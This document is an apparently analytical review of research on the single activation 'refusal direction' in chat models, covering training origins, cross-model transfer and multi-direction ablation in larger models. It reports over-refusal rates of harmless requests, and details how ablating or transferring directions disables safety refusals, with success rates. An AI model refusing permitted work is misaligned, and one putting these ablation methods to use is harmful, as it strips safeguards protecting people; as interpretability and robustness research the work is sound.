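Models in the same family share much of their training. Yi 6B and Yi 34B had the same pretraining text, and their developers fine-tuned both for 300 steps at the same learning rate. The only difference in the listed settings is the amount of random noise added during fine-tuning. Qwen's developers trained their reward models on people's comparisons of replies from Qwen models of several sizes.

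Some families also share features. Llama-2 and Llama-3 have the same developer and related recipes. Yi's developers based their code on an earlier LLaMA model, and both Yi and Qwen use a chat format modelled on OpenAI's.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent observations a clustered sample is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models, thirteen in this study, and m is the average number per family, 2.6. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike models in the same family are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than models from different families, and 1 if they always give the same result. The thirteen models provide as much information as thirteen independent observations if ρ is 0, about seven if it is 0.5, and five if it is 1.

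The number of independent models affects what we can infer about others. If thirteen models drawn independently at random all had a refusal direction, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 21% of such models lack one. With five models, that limit rises to 45%. Both figures are optimistic because the researchers chose well-known open models rather than drawing them at random.

The headline result can't be used to estimate ρ because all thirteen models passed, but the HarmBench results vary. With their default system prompts, the three Qwen models tested complied with 78% to 84% of harmful requests after ablation, while the three Llama-2 models complied with 4% to 23%. These figures give a ρ of about 0.98, so the six models provide about as much information as two independent observations. Without the system prompts, ρ falls to about 0.2. Six models allow only rough estimates, but family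 clearly matters much more for some properties than for others. Further analysis suggested that the content of the prompts didn't fully explain the gap between the families, so Arditi and colleagues suspect that the families respond differently to system prompts in general.

Comparing models that share a training recipe helps isolate the effect of size. The Yi pair shows fairly cleanly that the refusal direction can persist when a model grows from 6 to 34 billion parameters. The comparison can't show why it persists, because both models learned to refuse from the same kind of data.

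### Family and size in behavioural audits

If the training recipe determines how a model refuses, models of different sizes in one family should behave alike, and models of similar size from different families may differ. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open chat models on four benchmarks. It used two of these models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, to judge whether each reply was a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one.

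Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters varied widely on a benchmark of borderline requests. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful ones. The figures were 0.8% and 0.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.3% and 29.7% for DeepSeek-R1-7B. Airavata-7B, an Indian model, had high rates of both, at 40.7% and 11.7%. Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03), so a model that refuses more harmless requests isn't necessarily safer.

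Successive generations of a family were more alike. Between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal on a hate-speech benchmark rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%, and unsafe answers stayed below 0.12%. Over-refusal stayed low across the Qwen models. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that post-training objectives influence refusal more than model size does.

The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The difference between the Llama and Qwen families was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for unsafe answers), because the comparison included only a few generations of each. The Llama models compared also have nearly the same number of parameters, so the comparison tests the effect of generation much more than that of size. Families also differ in their pretraining text and architecture, which could account for some of the gap.

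Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared sizes more directly in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. They gave 200 harmful requests to 16 models and had GPT-5.5 label features of each refusal, such as whether it apologised, condemned the request or offered an alternative. The frequency of these features differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, but by 8.7 points between Qwen3 8B and 32B. The smaller Qwen model apologised in 14% of its refusals and the larger one in 61%. Li and colleagues suggest that the models' training methods may explain why size has such inconsistent effects.

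Size probably has some effect on how well models judge requests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that larger models are better at telling adversarial requests from borderline ones, which makes it easier to avoid harmful replies without refusing needlessly. So the same training recipe can produce better-calibrated refusals in a larger model.

Li and colleagues also found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. Even if the refusal direction depends on stock openings, this change may not affect it, because a model that stops apologising may just use a new stock opening, such as "I can't help with that". Only about 3% of refusals began with a lead-in specific to the request, so most newer models probably still start their refusals in a fairly uniform way.

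None of these audits examined the models' activations. Two models can refuse in the same words through different internal mechanisms, so the audits are only indirect evidence that the training recipe shapes the refusal direction.

### How the first word of a refusal could create a direction

Labunets describes how repeated openings could produce a single direction. At the end of the network, a model compares its activation vector h with a vector w_k for each token k in its vocabulary, and gives a higher probability to tokens whose vectors match h more closely.

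Suppose the training data require the reply to begin with token r. The loss is −ln p(r), where p(r) is the probability that the model currently gives that token. The quickest way to reduce this loss is to move h in the direction

w_r − Σ p(k) w_k

The sum is the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. Training therefore pushes h towards w_r, the vector for r, and away from the vectors of the tokens the model currently predicts. If every refusal begins with "I", w_r is the same for harmful requests on any topic.

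For example, suppose a model has only two possible first tokens, "I" with the vector (2, 0) and "Sure" with the vector (0, 2). On a request about fraud, it gives "Sure" a probability of 90%, so the weighted average is (0.2, 1.8) and the push is (1.8, −1.8). On a request about explosives, it gives "Sure" a probability of 60%, so the average is (0.8, 1.2) and the push is (1.2, −1.2). The second push is shorter but has the same direction. With a real vocabulary, the pushes would be only roughly parallel, because the model's predictions vary in more ways.

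Training changes a model's activations only indirectly, through its parameters, so the actual movement could be different, especially in the middle layers. Labunets measured this movement in the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model. He took one tiny training step on the first token of a single refusal, recorded how the activations for that request moved, and restored the original parameters before trying the next request.

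On average, steps towards refusals moved activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards compliant replies or random English words moved them the opposite way. The effect appeared mainly at layer 7, one of the layers where ablation works best, and partly at the last layer.

At layer 7, the main axis of movement had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, compared with about 0.02 for two typical random vectors with the same number of dimensions. But the squared cosine is only 0.31, so more than two-thirds of the axis's squared length lies in other directions. The first-token loss explains a substantial part of the geometry, but far from all of it.

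This is also limited evidence about the origin of the direction, because Labunets measured the steps in a finished chat model, where moving along the refusal direction already makes a refusal opening more likely. A training step that makes the opening more likely should tend to move activations along that direction however it arose, so the measurements might look much the same if pretraining had created it.

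The released versions of OLMo 2 suggest when in training the refusal direction appears. On 60 harmful requests, the base model refused little and ablation had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of them and had a working refusal direction. The later versions, also trained with DPO and reinforcement learning, had very similar directions. Preference optimisation apparently kept the direction present after supervised fine-tuning, which could be why Arditi and colleagues found one under both types of post-training.

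Ablation was less effective in the supervised version than in the later ones, and Du and colleagues found the same in a supervised version of Llama-3.1. The later stages may therefore increase the model's dependence on the direction without rotating it much. The versions differ in training data and number of updates as well as method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one stage. Labunets also notes that the base model might refuse through a mechanism that a difference-in-means doesn't detect.

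### Measuring how concentrated refusal is

Changing the refusals in the training data is a better test of the recipe explanation. If the explanation is right, refusals with more varied openings will spread refusal over more directions. Labunets measures this spread with the stable rank.

Take the activations for a set of harmful requests, subtract the harmless average from each, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. The matrix has a list of singular values, which measure how far its rows extend along each of several perpendicular directions. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared:

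stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For singular values of (10, 1, 1), it is 102/100, or 1.02, because nearly all of the sum comes from one direction. For (5, 5, 5), it is 75/25, or 3. The ordinary rank is 3 in both cases because it is the number of non-zero singular values, regardless of their size.

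In OLMo 2, the stable rank was between about 1 and 3 for sets of 60 harmful requests. A large shift that all the requests share is enough to make the stable rank low, even if the requests also differ in many smaller ways.

Stable rank can also measure how varied the openings are. If each refusal is a row with a 1 in the column for its first token and 0 elsewhere, the stable rank is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common first token. It is 1 if every refusal starts with "I" and 16 if sixteen first tokens are equally common. If 80% start with "I", it is 1.25 however varied the other 20% are, so adding a few unusual refusals to a dataset should make little difference.

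### What varied openings changed

Labunets first varied the target openings without training the model. He paired 80 harmful requests that OLMo 2 refuses with "I" with refusals drawn from a pool of between 1 and 16 openings. More openings raised the stable rank of the gradients (the changes to the activations that would reduce the loss fastest) from the last layer back to layer 7, where the stable rank averaged 2.27 times its value at the last layer.

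There is a mathematical reason to expect the variety to carry over between layers. If one matrix B converts the last layer's gradients, A, into an earlier layer's, then

sr(A) / κ² ≤ sr(AB) ≤ κ² sr(A)

where sr is the stable rank and κ is the ratio between the most and the least that B stretches any vector. The bound is very loose in practice. The approximate matrix that Labunets fitted had a κ of about 15, which allows the stable rank to change by a factor of up to 238. The measured factor of about two is much more informative.

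He then selected sets of harmful requests whose refusals in an existing dataset differed in how varied their openings were. Sets with more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and ablation was somewhat less effective on them. But requests with varied refusals may be more varied themselves. OLMo 2's own refusals of these requests also began much more uniformly than those in the dataset, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to the openings.

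In the best experiment, Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 refusal openings in balanced proportions. He compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions, so that ablation had about the same number of refusals to remove in each. Copies trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank in the middle and late layers, and ablation stopped fewer of their refusals.

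He also followed two of the conditions throughout training. With eight openings, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points, and with sixteen by at most 37.5. If these rates come from the 40 training questions, the largest reductions were 22 and 15 refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. The trend across all five conditions is better evidence than this comparison.

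The questions were harmless, so the model can't have refused them because it recognised harm. Training on repetitive refusals was apparently enough to make refusal depend heavily on one direction, as the recipe explanation predicts. But Labunets started from a chat model that already had a refusal direction. The training may have only taught it to use that direction for chemistry too, while the more varied openings forced it to learn something new. Starting from a base model with no working refusal direction would distinguish between these explanations.

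Ablation also remained fairly effective with sixteen openings. Either the refusals shared something besides their first word, or the model still relied on its old direction. Persistence would predict a shared mechanism of this kind, so the experiment shows that the recipe affects the geometry, but not that the recipe alone determines it.

In both conditions Labunets followed, ablation worked best around when the model first reached its highest refusal rate, then became less effective with more training. This is also puzzling, because developers train chat models for much longer, yet ablation still works on them. Something about full-scale post-training must keep refusal concentrated, and the small experiment doesn't reproduce it.

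### The limits of a single small model

OLMo 2 1B is smaller than any of the thirteen models in the 2024 study, and Labunets describes his work as primarily a case study of one model family. A larger model might respond differently to varied openings. It could learn that sixteen phrases all mean the same thing and represent them with one "decline" feature, in which case the direction would persist after a change of recipe. It could also have enough capacity to represent each phrase separately. Results from one model size can't show which is more likely.

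The training also differed from normal post-training. The model saw one example at a time, and every example was a refusal, whereas developers usually mix a small share of refusals into a large set of ordinary conversations. Labunets calculated the loss only for the first token of each refusal. In normal post-training, the later tokens also affect the parameters, and could either reinforce the shared direction or add others.

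His derivation applies only to supervised fine-tuning. RLHF and DPO have different objectives, and Arditi and colleagues classify three of their five model families under preference optimisation. The refusal directions in successive versions of OLMo 2 are similar, which suggests that the difference in objectives may not matter much, but this evidence comes from only one model.

The ablation test was also unusually favourable to ablation, because Labunets estimated each direction from the same requests on which he tested it. The direction might work less well on other requests. He ablated only one direction at a time. Refusal that has spread over several directions may still depend on a few of them, so a weaker effect from ablating one direction doesn't show that the mechanism has become complex. Labunets doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defence.

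### Other changes to training

Qi and colleagues, whose 2024 work Labunets cites, found that the largest updates in safety fine-tuning fall on the first few tokens of a reply. Spreading the updates more evenly over the reply made models more resistant to later fine-tuning that removes refusals. This supports the idea that ordinary refusal training is shallow, though resistance to fine-tuning is different from resistance to ablation.

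A related approach is adversarial training, in which a model learns to behave safely while something interferes with it. Yu and colleagues found that ablating the refusal direction approximates the most damaging disturbance to a model's safety, and they propose adversarial training that uses this ablation. This training should make refusal less dependent on the direction, because the model has to learn to refuse without it.

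Longer refusals could have a similar effect, but only if their openings vary. Adding a paragraph of reasons after "I'm sorry" leaves the first token unchanged, so beginning with a discussion of the particular request would be a greater change.

Chua and colleagues' fine-tuning method made the harmfulness and refusal directions more alike, so developers can deliberately change how the two directions relate. But when Du and colleagues moved a refusal direction between two versions of Llama-3.1 8B with different post-training, it still worked. This is evidence against the training recipe strongly shaping the direction, unless the two versions' refusals were very similar.

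If narrow training on an unrelated behaviour also leaves a single direction, there may be nothing special about refusal. According to Labunets, a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a narrow domain leaves traces in a model's activations that researchers can use to identify the purpose of the training. This suggests that narrow fine-tuning commonly leaves simple, readable changes. But a readable trace may not affect behaviour, and only ablation and addition can show whether it does.

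Du and colleagues found that the base model's truthfulness direction also worked in the chat model. Pretraining can evidently produce a single working direction without any repetitive replies to learn from, so the refusal direction's simplicity is not enough to show that it came from the training recipe.

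## Carrying the direction from one model to another

If separately trained models refuse by the same mechanism, a refusal direction from one should also control refusal in another. Testing this is harder than testing transfer between a base model and its chat version, because unrelated models don't share coordinates.

### Why the direction needs translating

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compared refusal directions from different models without converting them and found that the directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.01.

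That doesn't show that the models refuse differently. Suppose someone turned every activation vector in a model by 90 degrees and adjusted the parameters to compensate. The model would give exactly the same replies, but a refusal direction of (3, 4) would become (−4, 3), at right angles to the original. Two separately trained models could differ in this way by accident.

"The same direction" therefore has to mean the same after some conversion, and allowing more kinds of conversion weakens the claim. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes this point about comparisons between models generally. It cites a result of Kornblith and colleagues that a similarity measure that ignores every invertible linear change usually can't distinguish two models if their activation vectors have at least as many entries as there are prompts. With 4,096 entries and 500 prompts,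 for example, a linear map can typically match one model's activations to the other's exactly, even if the models have nothing in common.

### How a transfer test works

To carry a refusal direction from model A to model B, researchers usually do the following:

1. They run both models on the same prompts and record the activations x_A and x_B.
2. They fit a map W that predicts x_B from x_A.
3. They compute the refusal direction r_A in model A and convert it to W r_A.
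4. They ablate or add W r_A in model B and measure how often it refuses.
5. They repeat the intervention with a random vector from model A, carried through the same map.

The random vector controls for effects of the map itself. A fitted map tends to send vectors towards the directions in which B's activations vary most, and the refusal direction may be one of these.

The choice of prompts for fitting the map matters even more. Suppose the researchers fit W on harmful and harmless requests and it predicts B's activations well. Because W is linear, it carries a difference between averages to the difference between the carried averages:

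W r_A = mean(W x_A, harmful) − mean(W x_A, harmless) ≈ mean(x_B, harmful) − mean(x_B, harmless) = r_B

The converted vector is then close to B's own refusal direction, almost regardless of how either model works. Ablating it roughly repeats the 2024 experiment in B, and success shows little except that B also has a refusal direction.

A map fitted only on ordinary prompts, such as requests for recipes or travel advice, is fitted without examples of refusal. If the mapped r_A still controls refusal in B, then refusal must be related to other representations in a similar way in both models. This is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than the same result from a map fitted on prompts that the models refuse.

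### Models that don't rely on attention

Bosco and Srinivasan tested whether refusal directions carry over between transformers and models that move information between tokens in other ways. Instead of using attention, Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model, keeps a running summary h of the text and updates it at each token. In simplified form:

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + b_t x_t

The current token determines how much of the old summary to keep (a_t) and how much new information to write (b_t). RWKV-6 updates a running state by a different rule, and Zamba2 7B combines state-space layers with attention. All of these models still add each layer's output to a residual stream, as transformers do.

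The researchers fitted W by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ ‖W x_A − x_B‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term penalises large entries in W, which makes it harder for the map to memorise individual prompts. They then ablated each converted direction on 200 harmful requests and had Llama Guard 3 judge the replies. These are the percentages of unsafe replies:

| Transfer | No ablation | Model's own direction | Converted direction | Random vector |
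|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba to Llama-3.1 8B | 2.5% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.0% |
| Mistral 7B to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% |
| Falcon-Mamba to Mistral 7B | 26.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B to Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0% | 42.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| Falcon3-Mamba to Llama-3.1 8B | 2.5% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 2.5% |

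The converted directions worked in all six cases. However, the researchers fitted the map on harmful and harmless prompts, so the argument above applies.

The random control doesn't remove this problem. Bosco and Srinivasan found that the map could give even a random vector a cosine similarity of up to 0.515 with the receiving model's refusal direction, far more than chance would produce. They therefore removed the refusal component from each random vector before testing it. Without this correction, random vectors had made the effect look non-specific in the transfer from Falcon-Mamba to Mistral. The corrected control shows that ablating some other converted vector doesn't produce unsafe replies, but it can't show whether the map would have turned an arbitrary vector into a refusal direction, which is the main worry.

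### Replacing the flexible map with a rotation

Bosco and Srinivasan recognised that a flexible map could construct the receiving model's refusal direction, so they also used an orthogonal map R, for which RᵀR is the identity matrix. Such a map can turn or reflect a space but can't stretch it. (Zamba2 has a different width, so there the map is a rotation only in part.) With the directions carried this way, ablation gave these rates of unsafe replies:

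| Receiving model | Source | No ablation | Converted direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama-3.1 8B | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral 7B | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama-3.1 8B | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space part | Llama-3.1 8B | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention part | Llama-3.1 8B | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The effect is clear in Falcon-Mamba and in the state-space part of Zamba2. In RWKV-6, the random vector alone produces a large share of the effect. The researchers discarded another transfer, from Falcon-Mamba to Mistral, in which 92.5% of the replies counted as unsafe but only 3% were coherent.

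They argue that a rotation has no freedom to construct a direction. I think this is too strong, because a rotation can turn any single direction into any other, so one fitted on harmful and harmless prompts can still line up the two refusal directions. The result also depended on first rescaling every dimension to a common spread. With that step, the converted directions had a similarity of 0.998 to Falcon-Mamba's own. Without it, the similarity was 0.68 for the direction from Llama and 0.35 for the one from Mistral, and ablation barely changed the replies.

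A rotation preserves the angle between two directions, so carrying two at once would be a harder test. The paper has figures for a rough version of this test. It measures a "persona" direction, the change that a role-playing prompt makes to the activations, and compares it with the refusal direction. In the outputs of individual layers, the cosine similarity between the two was −0.30 in Falcon-Mamba, +0.08 in Llama and −0.11 in Mistral. An exact rotation would have left these numbers equal. But the rescaling can alter angles, and the layers differ, so the mismatch is only weak evidence that the models share less than a full rotation would imply.

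### Categories of harm that the map never saw

Bosco and Srinivasan tested unfamiliar requests with XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with harmless ones that look similar. They left out one of its eight categories, fitted a harm classifier and the rotation on the other seven, and applied the converted classifier to the missing one. In Falcon-Mamba, classifiers carried over from Llama and from Mistral both had an average AUC of 0.95, the same as Falcon-Mamba's own. On discrimination, the hardest category, the converted classifier scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own scored 0.78.

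So the conversion isn't tied to particular topics. The researchers also point out that the two classifiers did poorly on the same categories, with a correlation of 0.99, and conclude that the map can't simply have recovered the receiving model's own direction. But the correlation doesn't rule this out, because a converted classifier identical to the model's own would have a correlation of 1 with it.

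As a further control, they fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, with Llama's activations for one prompt and Falcon-Mamba's for another. The converted classifier's AUC fell to 0.33. If harmful prompts had still been paired with other harmful ones, the rotation should have preserved the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts. The low score suggests that the pairs mixed the two groups, in which case the control shows only that the rotation must be fitted on pairs that match in harmfulness.

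Converted directions did help when labelled examples from the receiving model were scarce. On an unfamiliar category of harm, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, a direction carried from Llama caught 74.2% of harmful prompts in Falcon-Mamba, compared with 62.8% for a direction computed from the same few examples in Falcon-Mamba itself. The converted direction drew on many labelled examples in Llama, which helped only because the two models represent harm in compatible ways.

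Codestral-Mamba 7B, a code model that received little safety training, rarely refuses anything. A classifier could separate harmful from harmless prompts in its activations with an AUC of 1.00, but adding the harmful-minus-harmless direction never made the model refuse while its text remained coherent. Harmful and harmless prompts could also be separated in five base Mamba models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters, with AUCs of 0.89 to 0.99. Both results fit the mixed explanation.

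### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models are transformers in which several smaller networks, called experts, replace the single MLP in a layer. A router gives each expert a probability p_e for each token, and the layer runs only the few with the highest. Their combined output is

y = Σ p_e · FFN_e(x)

where FFN_e(x) is the output of expert e. Different tokens therefore pass through different parameters, which might have prevented any one direction from controlling refusal.

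In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction in the residual stream of each of three models, GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE 1B-7B. They did not transfer a direction from one model to another. When they subtracted each model's own direction while it processed 100 harmful requests, the models answered 65% to 95% of them, depending on the model and the system prompt.

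To find the source of this signal, the researchers then forced each expert in turn to process every token, computed a difference-in-means from its output alone, and subtracted that instead. When they searched across layers and token positions, the best single expert produced 78% of the original effect on average. At the layer and position where the full residual-stream vector had worked best, a single expert produced only 54%. Some of this gap is expected because the residual stream also contains the output of attention and of all the earlier layers.

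Interventions at the fixed location recovered an average of 76% of the full effect with no system prompt, but only 46% with safety-related system prompts. An instruction to be careful seems to have effects that the direction doesn't fully capture, as with Llama-2 in the 2024 study.

Earlier work identified "safety experts" as those the router selects more often for harmful prompts. Marbut and colleagues found that this poorly predicted which experts supply an effective direction. An expert can process many harmful requests without doing much to make the model refuse them.

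These results show that the refusal direction also appears in another kind of model, but they also show that finding a working direction is little help in identifying what produces it. A vector in the residual stream can have the same effect whether it comes from one MLP or from uneven contributions by dozens of experts and attention heads.

### Maps fitted without refusal data

The best available transfer test is in Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. They fitted maps between seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which gives 42 pairs counting both directions. They trained the maps on prompts from LIMA, a small, varied collection of ordinary instructions, and used no refusal data in training.

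Most earlier methods matched each layer with one layer at a similar relative depth. Sudakov and colleagues instead predict each layer ℓ of model B from a weighted mixture of all the layers j of model A:

x_B,ℓ ≈ F(Σ_j α_ℓj x_A,j)

The weights α_ℓj are positive, add up to 1, and can change with the prompt. All the layers share the conversion F. The fitted weights matched layers roughly in order of depth, but each layer drew on a band of several layers in the other model, and limiting it to one made the predictions worse. This may partly explain why the 2024 search chose vectors from such different depths.

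To test refusal, the researchers converted the receiving model's activations into the other model's space, changed them along that model's refusal direction, and converted them back. They also converted the unchanged activations there and back and applied only the difference between the two results, which largely cancels the conversion errors. They tuned the strength of the change for each pair of models on separate validation requests.

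The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Each row is a model that received a vector, and each column is the model that supplied it.

| Receiving model | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | – | 83.6 | 84.7 | 36.3 | 47.1 | 84.0 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3B | 77.8 | – | 76.8 | 33.3 | 36.1 | 79.3 | 77.9 |
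| Llama 8B | 70.5 | 65.5 | – | 15.1 | 13.2 | 72.5 | 44.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 72.8 | 54.6 | 65.8 | – | 73.7 | 56.4 | 62.2 |
| Qwen 3B | 66.3 | 30.6 | 54.9 | 25.6 | – | 58.3 | 58.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 37.4 | 40.7 | 41.3 | 11.1 | 12.1 | – | 43.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 21.1 | 18.7 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 27.6 | – |

The average is about 49%, which is impressive for maps fitted without any examples of refusal. In the two smaller Llama models, vectors from Qwen 7B and Gemma 2B worked nearly as well as vectors from other Llamas. Some of what controls refusal evidently has a similar place in the activation spaces of models from different developers.

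Vectors from the two smaller Qwen models mostly transferred badly, even into Qwen 7B. In six pairs, all with vectors from those two models, the setting that produced the most unsafe replies added the refusal direction instead of subtracting it, so it must have disrupted refusal in some other way. This is one reason to compare against a random vector carried through the same map, but the steering experiments compare only against other kinds of map, the model without steering, and vectors computed in the model itself.

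Gemma 2B was the hardest model to affect. Maps to or from Gemma were also less accurate, so the low figures may reflect a poor map rather than a different way of refusing. The choice of map can greatly change the result. The vector from Qwen 1.5B made Llama 8B give unsafe replies in only 15.1% of cases, but a simpler map that paired the models' last layers raised this to 94.8%. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that two models lack a shared mechanism.

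Larger models also responded less to the converted vectors. The rate of unsafe replies, averaged over the six vectors each model received, fell with model size from 70% to 64% to 47% in the Llama models and from 64% to 49% to 31% in the Qwen models. Larger models may refuse more robustly, or the maps into them may be worse. Either way, a vector from a small model may not work in a much larger one.

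The vector's strength also mattered. Qwen 7B's vector produced 30.0% unsafe replies in Llama 1B at the strength chosen for Qwen 7B, and 84.0% after the strength was tuned. The maps apparently preserve a useful direction much better than its scale.

### Do models converge on the same representations?

Cristofano's claim that models share universal refusal circuits goes further than these results. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024) is broader still, but recent work has narrowed it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that wider and deeper networks score higher on common similarity measures simply because of their size. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure, but models still agreed on which items are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation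 Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise separates the relations between items from the distances between them, and argues that models converge on the relations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a finding by Koepke and colleagues that even agreement about neighbours, between vision and language models, falls sharply on larger sets of items unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion. A refusal direction depends on where harmful requests as a whole lie relative to harmless ones. Two models could agree on which requests are neighbours and still arrange the two groups differently, so the corrected hypothesis gives little reason to expect a refusal direction to transfer.

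### Which pairs of models would settle the question

Fitting maps without refusal data rules out the circular result, but not the recipe explanation. Suppose two developers both trained their models to refuse with "I'm sorry". If the refusal direction mostly represents an apologetic opening, a map fitted on ordinary conversations could still carry it across, because the map can capture how both models represent the first words of a reply. The persistence explanation also predicts success for this pair, so success wouldn't show which explanation is right.

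None of these studies controlled how the models learned to refuse. Model family is a rough substitute, but the results are mixed. In Sudakov and colleagues' results, Llama models gave unsafe replies 76% of the time on average with vectors from other Llamas, and 52% with vectors from other families. For Qwen models, the averages were 40% with vectors from other Qwens and 52% with vectors from other families.

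A better experiment would start from base models of different families whose pretraining data contained no chatbot refusals, and teach each to refuse in a chosen way. Two kinds of pair would then give opposite predictions:

| Pair of models | Persistence | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse harmful requests, one with a stock opening and the other with many different openings | The direction transfers | The direction transfers weakly or not at all |
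| Both refuse with the same stock opening, one for harmful requests and the other for harmless chemistry questions | The direction transfers weakly or not at all | The direction transfers |

Labunets's chemistry experiment shows that the unusual refusal training is feasible, although his model had already learned to refuse harmful requests. If the mixed explanation is right, researchers would need to carry separate directions for harm and refusal. The harm direction should then transfer in the first pair even if the refusal direction doesn't.

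If the refusal direction didn't work in the receiving model, a poor map between the models could be the reason. Researchers could test the map by using it to carry over another direction, one that represents whether a statement is true. If that direction worked and the refusal direction didn't, a poor map would be a much less likely explanation.

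## Whether one direction still suffices in larger models

Most of the transfer experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they can't show whether one direction still controls refusal in larger models, even when it is computed in the model itself. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but some later studies that compare sizes within a family report that one direction stops being enough or has a weaker effect as models grow. Others report that larger models are easier to steer by changing their activations.

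Some of these results conflict less than they seem to because they address different questions: whether a model has a refusal direction at all, how strongly a change along that direction affects refusal, and how many directions researchers must remove before refusals stop.

Suppose, as before, that a model refuses whenever its total score exceeds 5. In a small model, one direction contributes 6 on a harmful request and two others contribute 1 each. Ablating the main direction lowers the total from 8 to 2, so the model stops refusing. In a larger model, three directions contribute 3 each. Ablating any one of them lowers the total from 9 to 6, so the model still refuses, and it takes a second ablation to stop it. On a harmless request with a score of 0, adding 3 along one of these directions doesn't cause a refusal, but adding 6 does. A researcher who tried only one ablation and one weak addition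 would wrongly conclude that the larger model had no refusal direction.

### Four sizes of Qwen3

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) compares four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and the previous-generation Qwen2.5 7B. The Qwen3 models are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before replying.

Winninger used a new method that finds several directions and ranks them by importance, then ablated the top one, three or five. As a check, he also ablated the ordinary difference-in-means vector. The test requests came from HarmBench, and a reply counted as harmful only if the model agreed to help and also gave harmful information. These are the percentages of harmful replies:

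| Model | No ablation | Difference-in-means | Top direction | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |

Ablating one direction stopped most refusals in the 1.7B model and about half in the 4B model, but it did little in the two larger ones. In the 8B model, it took three directions to stop more than half of refusals. In the 14B model, ablating even five stopped only 19%, so the experiment doesn't establish how many directions would be enough, or whether any small number would be.

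The two language models that judged the replies agreed only 84% of the time, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between 80% and 7% is far too large to come from disagreement between the judges.

The difference-in-means results make it less likely that the new method missed a good direction in the larger models. Winninger also tried the gradient search from *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* and a method that computes separate vectors for different topics of harm. In the 8B model, the gradient search produced 23% harmful replies with one direction and 34% with five, while the topic method produced 2% with one and 37% with five.

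Ablating up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of the 8B and 14B models unchanged, but in the 1.7B model, ablating random directions raised harmful replies from 22% to 45%. Part of the effect in the smallest model therefore probably comes from ablation disturbing the model, whichever direction is removed. This would make the real difference between sizes somewhat smaller than the table shows.

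The additional directions may not be refusal directions in the full sense. Adding the first direction made the 8B model refuse harmless requests. The second did so for some requests but soon turned the output into nonsense, the third and fourth had little effect, and the fifth had none. Ablation was also much less effective when Winninger left the first direction in place and removed only the others. One direction still seems to matter most, and other features seem to help the model keep refusing after that direction is removed.

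Ablation lowered the 14B model's score on the MMLU exam questions, and Winninger can't explain why. A damaged model might stop refusing but still fail to give any useful harmful information, and that reply would count as safe. The 19% may therefore understate how many refusals stopped.

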